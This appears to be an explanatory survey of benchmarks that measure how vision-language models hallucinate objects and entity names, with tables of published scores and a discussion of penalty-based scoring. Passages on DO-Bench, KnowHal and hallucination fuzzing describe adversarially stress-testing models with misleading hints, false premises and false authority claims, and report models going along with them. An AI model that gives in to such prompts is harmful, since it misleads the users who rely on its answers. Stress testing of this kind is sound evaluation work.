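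The ORIC benchmark has 1,000 pictures and 2,000 questions. To find unexpected objects, the researchers gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a picture, without the picture, and asked whether a smaller object would also be there. They kept the objects for which GPT-5 answered no. To find plausible but absent objects, they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. They found the most similar other photograph in the collection and kept the absent objects that best matched it.

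The table shows results on both tests, averaged over four wordings. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and yes-rate in *ORIC*.

| Model | Accuracy, POPE → ORIC | Yes-rate, POPE → ORIC | Absent objects accepted | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.6% → 78.8% | 44.6% → 42.1% | 6% → 13% | 17% → 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.0% → 79.6% | 47.7% → 44.9% | 10% → 15% | 14% → 25% |
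| InternVL3-9B | 88.7% → 77.0% | 48.0% → 44.6% | 9% → 18% | 13% → 28% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 87.0% → 75.2% | 50.7% → 56.4% | 14% → 31% | 12% → 18% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 84.1% → 64.9% | 37.3% → 23.3% | 3% → 8% | 29% → 62% |

On POPE, GPT-5 scores within a point of several small open models, including the much older LLaVA-1.6-13B (88.1%). POPE's labels also contain errors, so differences of about a point at this level mean little. Most of these models now miss present objects more often than they report absent ones, the opposite of LLaVA's problem in 2023.

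GLM-4v-9B has the lowest false-yes rate in the table on both tests, but only because it rarely answers yes, and it misses 62% of the present objects in ORIC. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered no to every question on both tests, which would give it a perfect false-yes rate. This probably reflects the test setup, because Augustin and colleagues found that a Llama 3.2 vision model recognised 80% of present objects when they asked about them.

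Part of the drop from POPE to ORIC has causes other than unexpected surroundings. Small objects, which are easier to miss, make up 45% of the objects in ORIC and 28% in POPE. GPT-5 also helped choose the questions about present objects, which may lower its own score. Neither problem explains why models accept more absent objects, since an absent object has no size and CLIP chose those questions. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 16.1% of the absent objects that CLIP chose, compared with 2.9% of those drawn at random. GPT-5 accepted 15.6% and 3.9%, respectively.

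In a smaller experiment, the researchers kept the pictures from 50 POPE questions and changed only the object asked about. For a picture of a cow in the countryside, for example, they asked about a sheep instead of a truck. Four models, including GPT-5, had macro F1 scores of 96% to 100% on the original questions and about 60% on the new ones. Because the researchers picked the new objects by hand, the results show how badly a model can do on the same photographs but don't measure how often it will do that badly.

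### Pictures that trigger a false yes

POPE and ORIC both start from COCO photographs and look for a difficult object. Augustin and colleagues worked the other way round, starting from an object and searching a collection of billions of web images for pictures that make a model see it. Their method, DASH, has four steps:

1. Create 50 search queries for the object. In one version, a language model writes descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In the other, an image generator adjusts a picture until the vision-language model says the object is there and a separate object detector says it is not.
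2. Retrieve 20 real images for each query. Keep those for which the model answers yes to "Can you see a [object] in this image?" and the detector finds nothing.
3. Retrieve 50 similar images for each of those and repeat the check, to find out whether the mistake is a pattern or a one-off.
4. Group the remaining images into clusters that look alike.

The researchers applied this to 380 kinds of object and three models, and found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. Some of the mistakes are easy to understand. PaliGemma, for example, reported a cello in pictures of sheet music and a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of empty mountain valleys. Others are stranger. A LLaVA-NeXT model reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs and bare feet. Another mistake was a leopard in pictures of beads. The researchers suggest that beads with a leopard pattern may explain this. A test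 limited to objects that plausibly appear together would probably never include a question about leopards and beads.

The search is automatic, so the detector may miss an object that is there. The researchers checked ten images for each object and found that 5.2% of the images contained the object and another 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the yes answers counted as false were real mistakes.

Images that led one model to report an absent object often had the same effect on other models, though the rates varied widely. On average, 56% of the images found with other models caused this error in the LLaVA-NeXT version built on the Vicuna language model, compared with 19% for Qwen2-VL-7B and 11% for Llama 3.2. Making the model larger barely helped, as the rate for Qwen2-VL-72B was 18%. Changing the image encoder made more difference. Among three models that differed only in their encoder, one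 made the error on 60% of the images and another on 43%, although the model with the lower rate also recognised fewer objects that were really there.

The researchers built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from these images. They took images in which both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2 had wrongly reported an object, had two people confirm that the object was absent, and added an equal number of images that do contain the object. DASH-B covers 70 kinds of object in 2,682 images. On average, three open models correctly rejected 96% of absent objects on POPE but only 49% on DASH-B.

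On the project's *DASH* leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did best but still accepted 23% of the absent objects. Larger models were not consistently better here either. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5 accepted 53%, the 26-billion version 43% and the 78-billion version 50%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

DASH-B rates are a poor guide to performance in everyday use, because the researchers selected images that fooled models. This selection also favours some models over others. The Vicuna version of LLaVA-NeXT is last on the leaderboard, but it was one of the three models that the researchers used to find the images. DASH-B is more useful for detecting improvements that POPE misses. When the researchers trained PaliGemma on other DASH images, its accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, while its POPE accuracy fell from 87.2% to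 86.4%.

### A familiar object with a part missing

An aeroplane nearly always has engines, so a model may report engines on an aeroplane that has none. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this with 118 pictures from which they had removed an essential part of an object. They removed most of the parts with an AI image editor and checked every result by eye. They then asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

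All ten models did well on the unedited pictures, where either of the first two answers counted as correct. On the edited pictures, only "not visible" was correct. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Correct on originals | Edited: "clearly visible" | Edited: "hard to see" | Edited: "not visible" (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
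| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6% | 27.1% | 2.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy of the ten, but it was the least likely to say that a missing part was clearly visible. In most of its mistakes, it chose the hesitant answer. It could rank as the worst model or one of the better ones, depending on how heavily the evaluator penalises hesitant mistakes. The test used only 118 pictures, so small differences between models mean little, and the researchers say they meant to show that the problem exists, not to rank models.

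They also tried to help the models in several ways, including giving them a simulated result from an object detector that had not found the part. When the result came before the model's answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 44.1% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 75.4% to 72.0%. When it came after a first answer, Qwen 3.5 Plus improved from 48.3% to 73.7%, but Claude reached only 48.3%. The detector result helped in some cases, but no model came close to its accuracy on the unedited pictures.

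Cropping and contrast tools helped little. One model cropped a picture of an aeroplane to inspect its tail, found no horizontal stabiliser, and concluded that the crop had cut it off. More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2 either. Its accuracy was 65.3% with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest reasoning setting, but the test was too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

### Weak sight or a misleading prompt

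When a model wrongly says that an object is absent, it may have failed to see the object, or seen it but followed what the prompt implied. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *DO-Bench* to separate these causes. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an object that looks out of place. They also made a copy of each scene and erased an object that would normally belong in it.

The researchers ask about each of the two objects four times. The first question is neutral, and the other three begin with false hints that sound increasingly certain. For an object that is present, these hints are "I suspect there is no [object] in the image", "I believe..." and "I am certain...". The picture stays the same, so any change in the answer comes from the text. The researchers also ask two neutral questions using a closer crop that shows the out-of-place object, for a total of ten questions per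 scene.

The answers give two scores. Perception ability is the share of correct answers on the two crops. Prior robustness measures how well the model resists the hints, based on the error rates across all four levels of pressure. The best possible value for each is 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Perception ability | Prior robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 88.5% | 92.7 | 91.5 |
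| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8% | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| InternVL2.5-2B | 47.6% | 89.1 | 36.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6% | 89.1 | 8.4 |

InstructBLIP-7B recognises a cropped object slightly more often than GPT-5.2 does, but it follows nearly every misleading hint. The two InternVL models have similar perception scores but differ greatly in robustness to hints. When given misleading hints, four InternVL2.5 models denied objects that were present less often with crops than with the full picture. Stronger hints still led to more denials, even with the closest crop.

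Low overall accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model hallucinates often, because denying an object that is present also counts as a mistake. Six of the ten questions are about an object in the picture, so a perfect model would answer yes 60% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes 27.6% of the time and had an accuracy of 65.8%. It accepted only about 2% of the absent objects, and nearly all of its mistakes were denials of objects in the picture.

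The scenes are artificial, and editing may leave traces that mislead a model. The researchers found no significant link between visible editing traces and false yes answers, and the same general pattern appeared in a small set based on 50 real photographs.

### When none of the answers is right

A multiple-choice question can suggest that one of the listed objects must be in the picture. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reject all the listed answers when none is correct. Its benchmark, HumbleBench, has 22,831 questions about objects, attributes and relations. Each question has five options, the last of which is "None of the above", the correct answer for 14.6% of the questions.

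A model that never chose "None of the above" would lose at most 14.6 points of accuracy, so overall accuracy can hide a failure to reject wrong options, much as F1 hides a tendency to answer yes. Qwen3-VL-235B was the most accurate of 27 models when one of the other options was right, at 83.0%, but when none was right, it chose "None of the above" only 34.6% of the time. That rate was 38.4% for GPT-5, 47.4% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 51.8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 52.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest among the large commercial models.

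Cambrian, an older open model, chose the option correctly 65.3% of the time, but it also chose the option on 28.6% of the questions that had a right answer among the other options. Gemini 2.5 Pro made this mistake on 4.9% of them.

Telling a model to be careful produces a similar trade-off. An instruction to choose "None of the above" when the visual evidence is insufficient made 20 open models more likely to reject the other options, but no better at identifying when to do so. Their average rate of correct use of "None of the above" rose from 25.7% to 37.4%, while incorrect use rose from 5.2% to 11.2%.

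Tong and colleagues also replaced every picture with random noise, which makes "None of the above" the only correct answer. The open models chose it 54.1% of the time, so nearly half of their answers described something that was not in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL chose it 90.5% of the time, and VILA1.5 only 12.7%.

Five people answered a sample of the original questions. When "None of the above" was correct, they chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the best commercial model on the same questions. This is weak evidence of a human advantage, because each person saw only eight such questions. On a separate set in which that answer was always correct, people chose it 62.0% of the time and GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a 9-billion-parameter open model, chose it 60.8% of the time.

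### Several pictures at once

People often give a model more than one picture, for example to find which photograph shows a lost item. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on this kind of task in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*. Their benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 questions, such as whether any of the pictures contains a surfboard or which one contains exactly three zebras.

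Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall accuracy of 64.4% and GPT-5 had 63.1%, against an average of 36.1% for all the models. These scores average four tasks (detecting objects, counting them, matching them with attributes and judging their positions), so they are not rates of object hallucination. On detection alone, GPT-5 scored 78.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.4%.

Detection accuracy fell most when there were many pictures. GPT-5 scored 91.4% on easy questions, 88.6% when the surroundings suggested an absent object, 78.4% when the object was small or partly hidden, and 55.3% when there were many pictures. Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 87.3% on easy questions to 30.7% with many pictures. These questions often have several answer options, so the percentages are not comparable with POPE's.

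Part of this drop would occur even if each picture were as easy as before. If a model has an independent 5% chance of falsely detecting a surfboard in each of eight pictures, it has a 34% chance of making at least one false detection. To check for an additional effect, Min and colleagues asked about the same pictures one at a time and combined the answers. Every model they compared did better this way than when given all the pictures together. Asking about each picture separately is slower but probably more reliable for checking whether an object appears anywhere in a set.

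### What direct questions miss

All of these tests are limited to objects the evaluator chooses. In a free description, a model may mention something absent from the image that nobody would have thought to ask about. Some researchers call false statements in free descriptions Type I hallucinations and false answers to specific questions Type II.

In a 2023 study, Li, Du and colleagues tested the same five models on both captioning and direct questions. The middle column below gives the share of objects in the captions that were invented, for each of two prompts. The last column gives the false-yes rates in two POPE settings, calculated from the published scores.

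| Model | Invented objects in captions | Absent objects accepted, random → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 2.6%, 2.5% | 16% → 45% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7%, 9.2% | 27% → 50% |
| LLaVA | 10.5%, 18.8% | 91% → 98% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1%, 18.2% | 100% → 100% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8%, 30.2% | 93% → 98% |

Asking about objects directly and checking captions identify the same best models but different worst ones. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question, yet mPLUG-Owl hallucinated more objects in its captions. The two methods also give very different estimates of how much a model hallucinates. LLaVA said yes to 91% of questions about randomly chosen absent objects, but at least four-fifths of the objects in its captions were actually in the image. A model that says yes to any object it is asked about may still write fairly accurate captions.

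Li, Du and colleagues also checked whether the models' individual answers matched their captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and its captions mentioned none of them. MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445, and its captions mentioned five. The researchers concluded that the yes-or-no answers reflect what the models perceive. The test is weak for InstructBLIP because its very short captions left little room for contradictions. The test also covers only the objects in POPE's questions.

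There seems to be no similar comparison for models from 2025 or 2026, but results from separate papers suggest that the gap remains. Qwen3-VL-8B answered yes to about 10% of POPE questions about absent objects, but about half of its long descriptions contained an invented object. Janus-Pro-7B made this POPE error more often than InternVL3-9B (14% against 9%), yet their per-caption CHAIR rates at 128 tokens were almost the same.

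One likely reason for the gap is that a POPE answer is a single word, so no earlier text from the model can influence it, whereas invented objects tend to appear late in a description.

In the two-week study of blind and low-vision people, however, the app was wrong more often in its answers to follow-up questions than in its first descriptions. Those questions were harder than "Is there a chair?", and many were about details that the first description had left out. Evaluations of such apps should test both descriptions and answers, with questions like those users ask.

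## Testing whether a model can name what it sees

CHAIR and POPE check whether a model is right about the kinds of objects in an image, not whether it can name a specific entity. To measure entity hallucination, an evaluator has to ask the model for the entity's name and compare the answer with the correct one.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, released a benchmark of such questions in January 2026. *WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 3,500 questions, such as "What bird is in the picture?" for a photograph of a chestnut shortwing. Every model got fewer than half right, though twelve attempted more than 96% of the questions.

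### How to write the questions

The questions cover nature, places, culture, objects, vehicles, entertainment, brands, sports and people. A wrong answer should mean that the model failed to name the thing and nothing else, so the researchers set four rules:

1. The model only has to recognise what is in the picture. A question about a company's founding date breaks this rule, because a model could recognise the logo and not know the date.
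2. The picture contains no text that gives the answer away, such as a label or a watermark.
3. The answer has to be as specific as the question. For a picture of a Bichon Frise, the model must give the breed, and "dog" is wrong. Otherwise a model could do well by giving safe, vague answers.
4. The picture has to rule out other reasonable answers.

Ten annotators chose a mix of famous and obscure subjects from Moonshot's internal word lists and found pictures of them on the web. No more than half of the subjects in any category could be specific to China, and such subjects made up 36% of the final set. Where a category had too few subjects from elsewhere, suggestions for more came from GPT and Kimi models.

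WorldVQA's questions cover kinds of things as well as particular entities. The samples in *Introducing WorldVQA*, the announcement by Moonshot's Kimi team, include the Cape of Good Hope, the EgyptAir logo and the iPhone 17 Pro, but also a roll cage, a shell bag and the floor exercise in gymnastics. The category scores, or a set of questions about only landmarks or species, would therefore measure how well a model names those better than the overall score does.

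A test picture and its caption may also be in a model's training data. To reduce this risk, the researchers turned each picture into an embedding and compared it with pictures from LAION and Common Crawl, two very large public collections of web data. They discarded any picture with a similarity above 0.95 (1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction) and took new pictures of the same subjects from video. This removes near-copies from the test. Other photographs of the same bird remain in the training data, as they should, because models learn its name from them. The check cannot detect copies in a developer's private data.

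The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether each picture alone was enough to prove the expected answer, giving it the picture, the question and the answer. Separately, an annotator answered each question without seeing the expected answer, and the researchers reviewed every mismatch. Gemini 3 Pro later came first on the benchmark. If it was more likely to approve pictures whose subject it recognised, using it as a checker gave it a small advantage, but there is no direct evidence of this.

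The researchers also dropped questions that all five models in a trial answered correctly, so the scores are lower than they would be on an unfiltered set.

### Marking the answers

Models answer in free text, so Zhou and colleagues used a judge model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120b. The judge reads the question, the answer and the ground truth, but does not see the picture. It gives each answer one of three labels:

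- **Correct:** the answer contains the right name and is at least as specific as the ground truth.
- **Incorrect:** the answer gives a wrong name, contradicts the ground truth or is too vague.
- **Unattempted:** the model says it doesn't know, suggests a web search, or gives no relevant information, true or false.

A hedge doesn't protect a wrong guess. "I'm not sure, maybe it's B" is incorrect if the answer is A.

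People checked 160 of the judge's decisions and disagreed with three, an agreement rate of 98.1%. With a sample of that size, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 5%. The judge is accurate enough to separate models ten points apart, but not models one point apart.

Under these rules, the share of incorrect answers only roughly measures how often a model invents names. The answer "flower" for a freesia is true but counts as incorrect, and the researchers report that models often gave such general answers to questions about nature and culture. An evaluator who wants to measure entity hallucination should add a fourth label for answers that are true but too vague.

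The judge also makes the opposite mistake of accepting answers more specific than the ground truth. Its instructions give an example in which the ground truth is "high winds" and an answer that suggests a tornado or a hurricane counts as correct. The judge can't see the picture, so it can't check whether the picture shows a tornado.

### The first results

The table shows eight of the 16 models. The wrong-answer rate is not in the published results, but it is easy to calculate:

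Wrong-answer rate = 100% − correct − declined

Correct given attempted = correct ÷ (100% − declined)

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 52.0% | 47.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9% | 0.1% | 63.0% | 36.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 59.8% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 66.6% | 29.5% |
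| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 59.2% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 9.1% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

These figures exclude the questions about people, leaving about 3,000. With that many questions, a score near 47% could shift about 1.8 points in either direction by chance, which is more than the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5.

Out of 3,000 questions, GPT-5.2 got about 105 more right than GPT-5.1, but also 222 more wrong. The two models were almost equally accurate on the questions they attempted, so the main difference is that GPT-5.2 declined to answer far less often. A developer worried about invented names might prefer GPT-5.1, despite its lower overall accuracy.

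About 71% of the answers GPT-5.1 gave were wrong, so Zhou and colleagues are too generous when they describe it as a conservative model that answers only when certain. Of the questions it did not get right, GPT-5.1 declined 22% and answered the rest incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro declined only about 1% of the questions it did not get right.

Scores also vary by category. Most models did best on sports or brands, which the researchers attribute to heavy web coverage. They conclude that models are "pop-culture savvy" but weak on nature and culture. The category scores only partly support this, because entertainment was the worst category for 10 of the 16 models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 29.0% on entertainment and 32.5% on nature, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 15.5% and 26.1%.

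A model's lead can vary widely by category. Gemini 3 Pro was 18.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on entertainment but only 1.6 points ahead on vehicles. For an app that identifies cars and aircraft, the overall ranking would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two models.

### When wrong names cost points

Accuracy treats a wrong name and "I don't know" alike, since neither earns a point. Zhou and colleagues also report an F-score, which they describe as the harmonic mean of the attempt rate and correct given attempted. Their published numbers do not fit that description. GPT-5.1 attempted 83.7% of the questions and got 29.3% of those right, which would give an F-score of 43.4%, but the published score is 26.7%. That number matches the harmonic mean of accuracy and correct given attempted:

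2 × 24.5 × 29.3 ÷ (24.5 + 29.3) = 26.7

The other models' scores fit the same formula, apart from small rounding differences.

This F-score gives a model only a little credit for declining. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted, so one more guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For GPT-5.1, that threshold is about 13%, so the model could improve its F-score with guesses that are wrong 85% of the time.

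A more direct method is to subtract points for wrong answers:

Score = correct − penalty × wrong

The table applies this formula to the same eight models. The scores are points per 100 questions.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 | −4.6 | −160.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3 | −5.3 | −160.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | −26.1 | −215.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 | −23.0 | −202.4 |
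| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | −38.6 | −238.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5 | −34.7 | −212.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 23.5 | −53.0 | −282.5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2 | −46.5 | −252.6 |

GPT-5.1 overtakes GPT-5.2 when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about half a point. At a penalty of one point, GPT-4o also overtakes Qwen3-VL-235B, which never declined to answer. At four points, GPT-5.1 overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 2.5 Pro named about 50% more things.

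The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong name does. If a model's chance of being right is c, answering gains c points on average and loses penalty × (1 − c). Answering is therefore worthwhile only if

c > penalty ÷ (1 + penalty)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong name, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 4, when it is more than 80% likely. An app that sorts holiday photos could use a low penalty. Even a penalty of 4 is probably too low for an app that identifies wild mushrooms, because a single wrong name could lead a user to eat a poisonous one.

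With a penalty of 1, all eight models guess wrong often enough to score below zero, so a useless program that declined every question would beat them. The same problem occurs in tests of factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, which also penalises wrong answers, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent*.

The recalculated scores are not quite fair to the models, because the WorldVQA prompt requests as much detail as possible without mentioning that wrong answers lose points or that a model may decline to answer. The results therefore show how the models behave by default. To measure how well a model can judge when to answer, an evaluator should state the penalty in the prompt.

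### Newer scores

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Kimi (2026) published results for it and four competitors on WorldVQA ForceAnswer, a variant of WorldVQA. Each score is the average of three runs.

| Model | WorldVQA ForceAnswer |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% |

Kimi does not define the variant, but its name suggests that models must answer every question. If so, every answer not scored as correct is wrong, and the wrong-answer rate is 43.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 ran with a fallback, so another model may have answered some of its questions.

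Forcing a model to answer can turn a declined question into a lucky guess, so the rule change could explain part of any rise since January. GPT-5.2 got 28.0% right and declined 5.4% in January, so it could have scored at most 33.4% if forced to answer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored well above that, so OpenAI's models do seem to have improved, assuming the questions are the same. The same calculation gives Claude Opus 4.5 a maximum of 40.2%, which is higher than Opus 4.8's score, so the 2.3-point gain between those two models may be due entirely to the rule change.

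Scores from different developers are even harder to compare. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA*, a page that collects published results, lists scores from 49.4 to 58.1 and gives 55.98% for Kimi K2.6. That is about five points higher than Moonshot's own figure for the newer and larger Kimi K3. The tests most likely used different settings, so a ranking that mixed the two sets of scores would be misleading. Models newer than these may do better.

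### Whether confidence means anything

A model that answers can still warn the user by giving its confidence. This is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by asking models for their best guess and a confidence score from 0 to 100%. They then calculated the expected calibration error in three steps:

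1. Group the answers by stated confidence.
2. For each group, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers.
3. Average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 95% confidence and gets half of them right, and gives another 20 answers with 60% confidence and gets 30% of those right. The gaps are 45 and 30 points, so the calibration error is

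0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 30 = 42%

The researchers also report a slope, which measures how much accuracy rises as confidence rises. In the example, confidence is 35 points higher in the first group and accuracy is 20 points higher, so the slope is about 0.57. The ideal values are 0% for the error and 1 for the slope.

| Model | Calibration error | Slope | Error if always 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
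| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 0.550 | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3% | 0.396 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.0% | 0.541 | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.0% | 0.252 | 71.5% |

Kimi K2.5 did best on both measures, but its error of 37.9% is still very large. Gemini 3 Pro stated a confidence of at least 95% in more than 85% of cases. If its accuracy was about the same as in the main test, a user who trusted only those answers would still get a wrong one at least 44% of the time.

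The last column, calculated from accuracy in the main test, shows the calibration error each model would have if it reported 95% confidence in every answer. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B both have actual errors within four points of these values. Most of the difference between their calibration errors therefore comes from Gemini naming more things correctly, not from its confidence being a better guide to which answers are right.

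GPT-5.1 is the exception, with a calibration error 28 points lower than constant 95% confidence would give. It was the only model that made real use of low confidence scores. Its confidence was lower overall than Gemini's, but its lower slope means its scores separated right answers from wrong ones less well. An app that hides doubtful answers needs that separation. A model that gave every answer 47% confidence and was right 47% of the time would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores wouldn't help the app decide which answers to show.

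### Why people are hard to test

About 500 of the WorldVQA questions, or 14%, ask for the name of a well-known person. Zhou and colleagues left these out of the overall scores because the closed models, which are available only through their developers' services, refused to answer so many of them. The researchers attribute the refusals to privacy and safety rules, so a model that refuses may still be able to identify the person.

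Including these questions would have distorted the results. If Gemini 3 Pro had refused all of them, its accuracy over the whole benchmark would have dropped from 47.4% to 40.6%, and its wrong-answer rate from 52.0% to 44.6%. It would have looked less knowledgeable and more careful, even though its knowledge and its caution on other subjects would have been the same.

The six open models did answer enough of these questions to get a score. Kimi K2.5 had an F-score of 50.9%, slightly higher than its overall score of 46.8%. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 26.2%, and the other four scored between 7% and 13%. This comparison may still not be entirely fair, because an open model can also have learned to refuse.

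The judge gives the same label to "I can't identify people from their appearance" and "I don't know who this is". An evaluator testing models on people should separate the two, because the first reflects a policy and the second a lack of knowledge. Reporting the share of refusals next to the accuracy on answered questions also helps. That accuracy is still hard to compare between models, because they differ in which people they will name.

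The missing scores matter because models do not refuse consistently across situations. Grok was among the models without a score for this category, but it had given a false name to the child in the photograph from Gaza. A high refusal rate on a benchmark does not show that a model will refuse when a user asks about a news picture.

### Tests that go beyond the name

WorldVQA tests whether a model can connect a picture with a name, but users often want a fact about the thing in the picture. SimpleVQA, a 2025 benchmark with about 2,000 questions in Chinese and English, tests short factual answers to such questions. Zhou and colleagues criticise it for mixing recognition with other skills, such as reading text or recalling facts. This mix makes it a more realistic test of some everyday questions, but a wrong answer does not show which skill failed. VisualSimpleQA, also from 2025, aims to evaluate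 the visual and factual parts separately.

*KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests naming, factual knowledge and resistance to false premises on the same pictures. It covers 1,800 entities, with one picture of each and eight questions per picture. Four are ordinary questions about the entity's name, a visible attribute, its relation to something else in the picture, and a fact from Wikipedia. The other four each contain a false premise that the model should reject. For a picture of Mukden Palace, an ordinary question might ask for the building's name, and a false-premise question might ask when work began on the Forbidden City shown in the picture.

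The table shows the share of correct answers for six of the 14 models tested. For questions with a false premise, an answer is correct if it rejects the premise.

| Model | Name | Fact | Name, false premise | Fact, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2 Mini | 93.0% | 69.2% | 27.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.6% | 79.2% | 40.1% | 27.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.6% | 63.4% | 31.8% | 25.5% |
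| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.9% | 56.3% | 52.9% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0% | 60.4% | 22.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.9% | 43.3% | 28.7% | 18.8% |

A model that can name an entity will not necessarily object when a user misidentifies it. Doubao Seed 2 Mini scored highest on names but rejected only about a quarter of the false premises about them. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.2 on ordinary questions about names and facts but was worse at rejecting false premises about either. Qwen3-VL-32B named fewer entities than Kimi K2.5 but was much harder to mislead.

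Kimi K2.5 named 87.6% of the entities in KnowHal but only 46.3% of those in WorldVQA. The main reason is probably that Li, Tan and colleagues picked distinctive, easily recognised entities for KnowHal, while the WorldVQA annotators deliberately included obscure ones. A high naming score on KnowHal is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle long-tail entities.

The researchers also combine the results into a Hallucination Proneness Score, where a lower value is better:

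Score = 1 − accuracy with false premises ÷ accuracy on ordinary questions

This score can favour weak models. Gemini 3 Flash rejected 49.3% of all false premises and InternVL3.5-8B only 33.3%. InternVL still gets the better score, 38.4% against Gemini's 43.0% (lower suggests less hallucination), because it also did badly on the ordinary questions. Li, Tan and colleagues recognise this problem and report both accuracies alongside the score.

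Part of the gap between results on ordinary questions and on questions with false premises could also come from how the researchers marked the answers. They compared answers to most ordinary questions with the expected text, but used GPT-4o-mini to judge most answers to questions with false premises. In a check of 300 answers from Doubao Seed 2 Mini, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people 94.3% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 92%, on questions about names.

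*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, also from August 2026, tests whether a model's answer stays correct when the question and the picture are changed. Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program altered inputs until it fails. The paper's software adds irrelevant text, false claims from a supposed authority, distracting backgrounds or extra pictures, while trying to keep the correct answer the same. It then learns which changes cause the most errors. The starting set has 2,170 questions, and the altered prompts are on average about 17 times as long as the originals.

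GPT-5.2's hallucination rate rose from about 28% to 34% under fuzzing, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 30% to 37%. Even without fuzzing, the models did worst on questions they should have refused. GPT-5.2 hallucinated on 85.5% of these and GPT-5.1 on 82.0%, which fits how rarely they declined to answer in WorldVQA.

The overall rates mix objects, instructions and knowledge, so they do not show how often fuzzing makes a model give a wrong name. The marking is also much less reliable than WorldVQA's. The main hallucination measure agreed with human annotators on only 74% of answers, and the researchers found it can give longer answers worse scores. Longer prompts often lead to longer answers, so some of the rise under fuzzing may come from the measure.

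The measure can also miss invented names. It counts an answer as a hallucination if it matches a wrong answer that the annotators listed in advance, and they listed fewer than one per question on average. If the list for Mukden Palace contained only "Forbidden City", the measure could miss a model's answer of "Summer Palace". A test of names should instead mark as wrong every specific name that differs from the correct one, after allowing for spelling, translation and alternative names.

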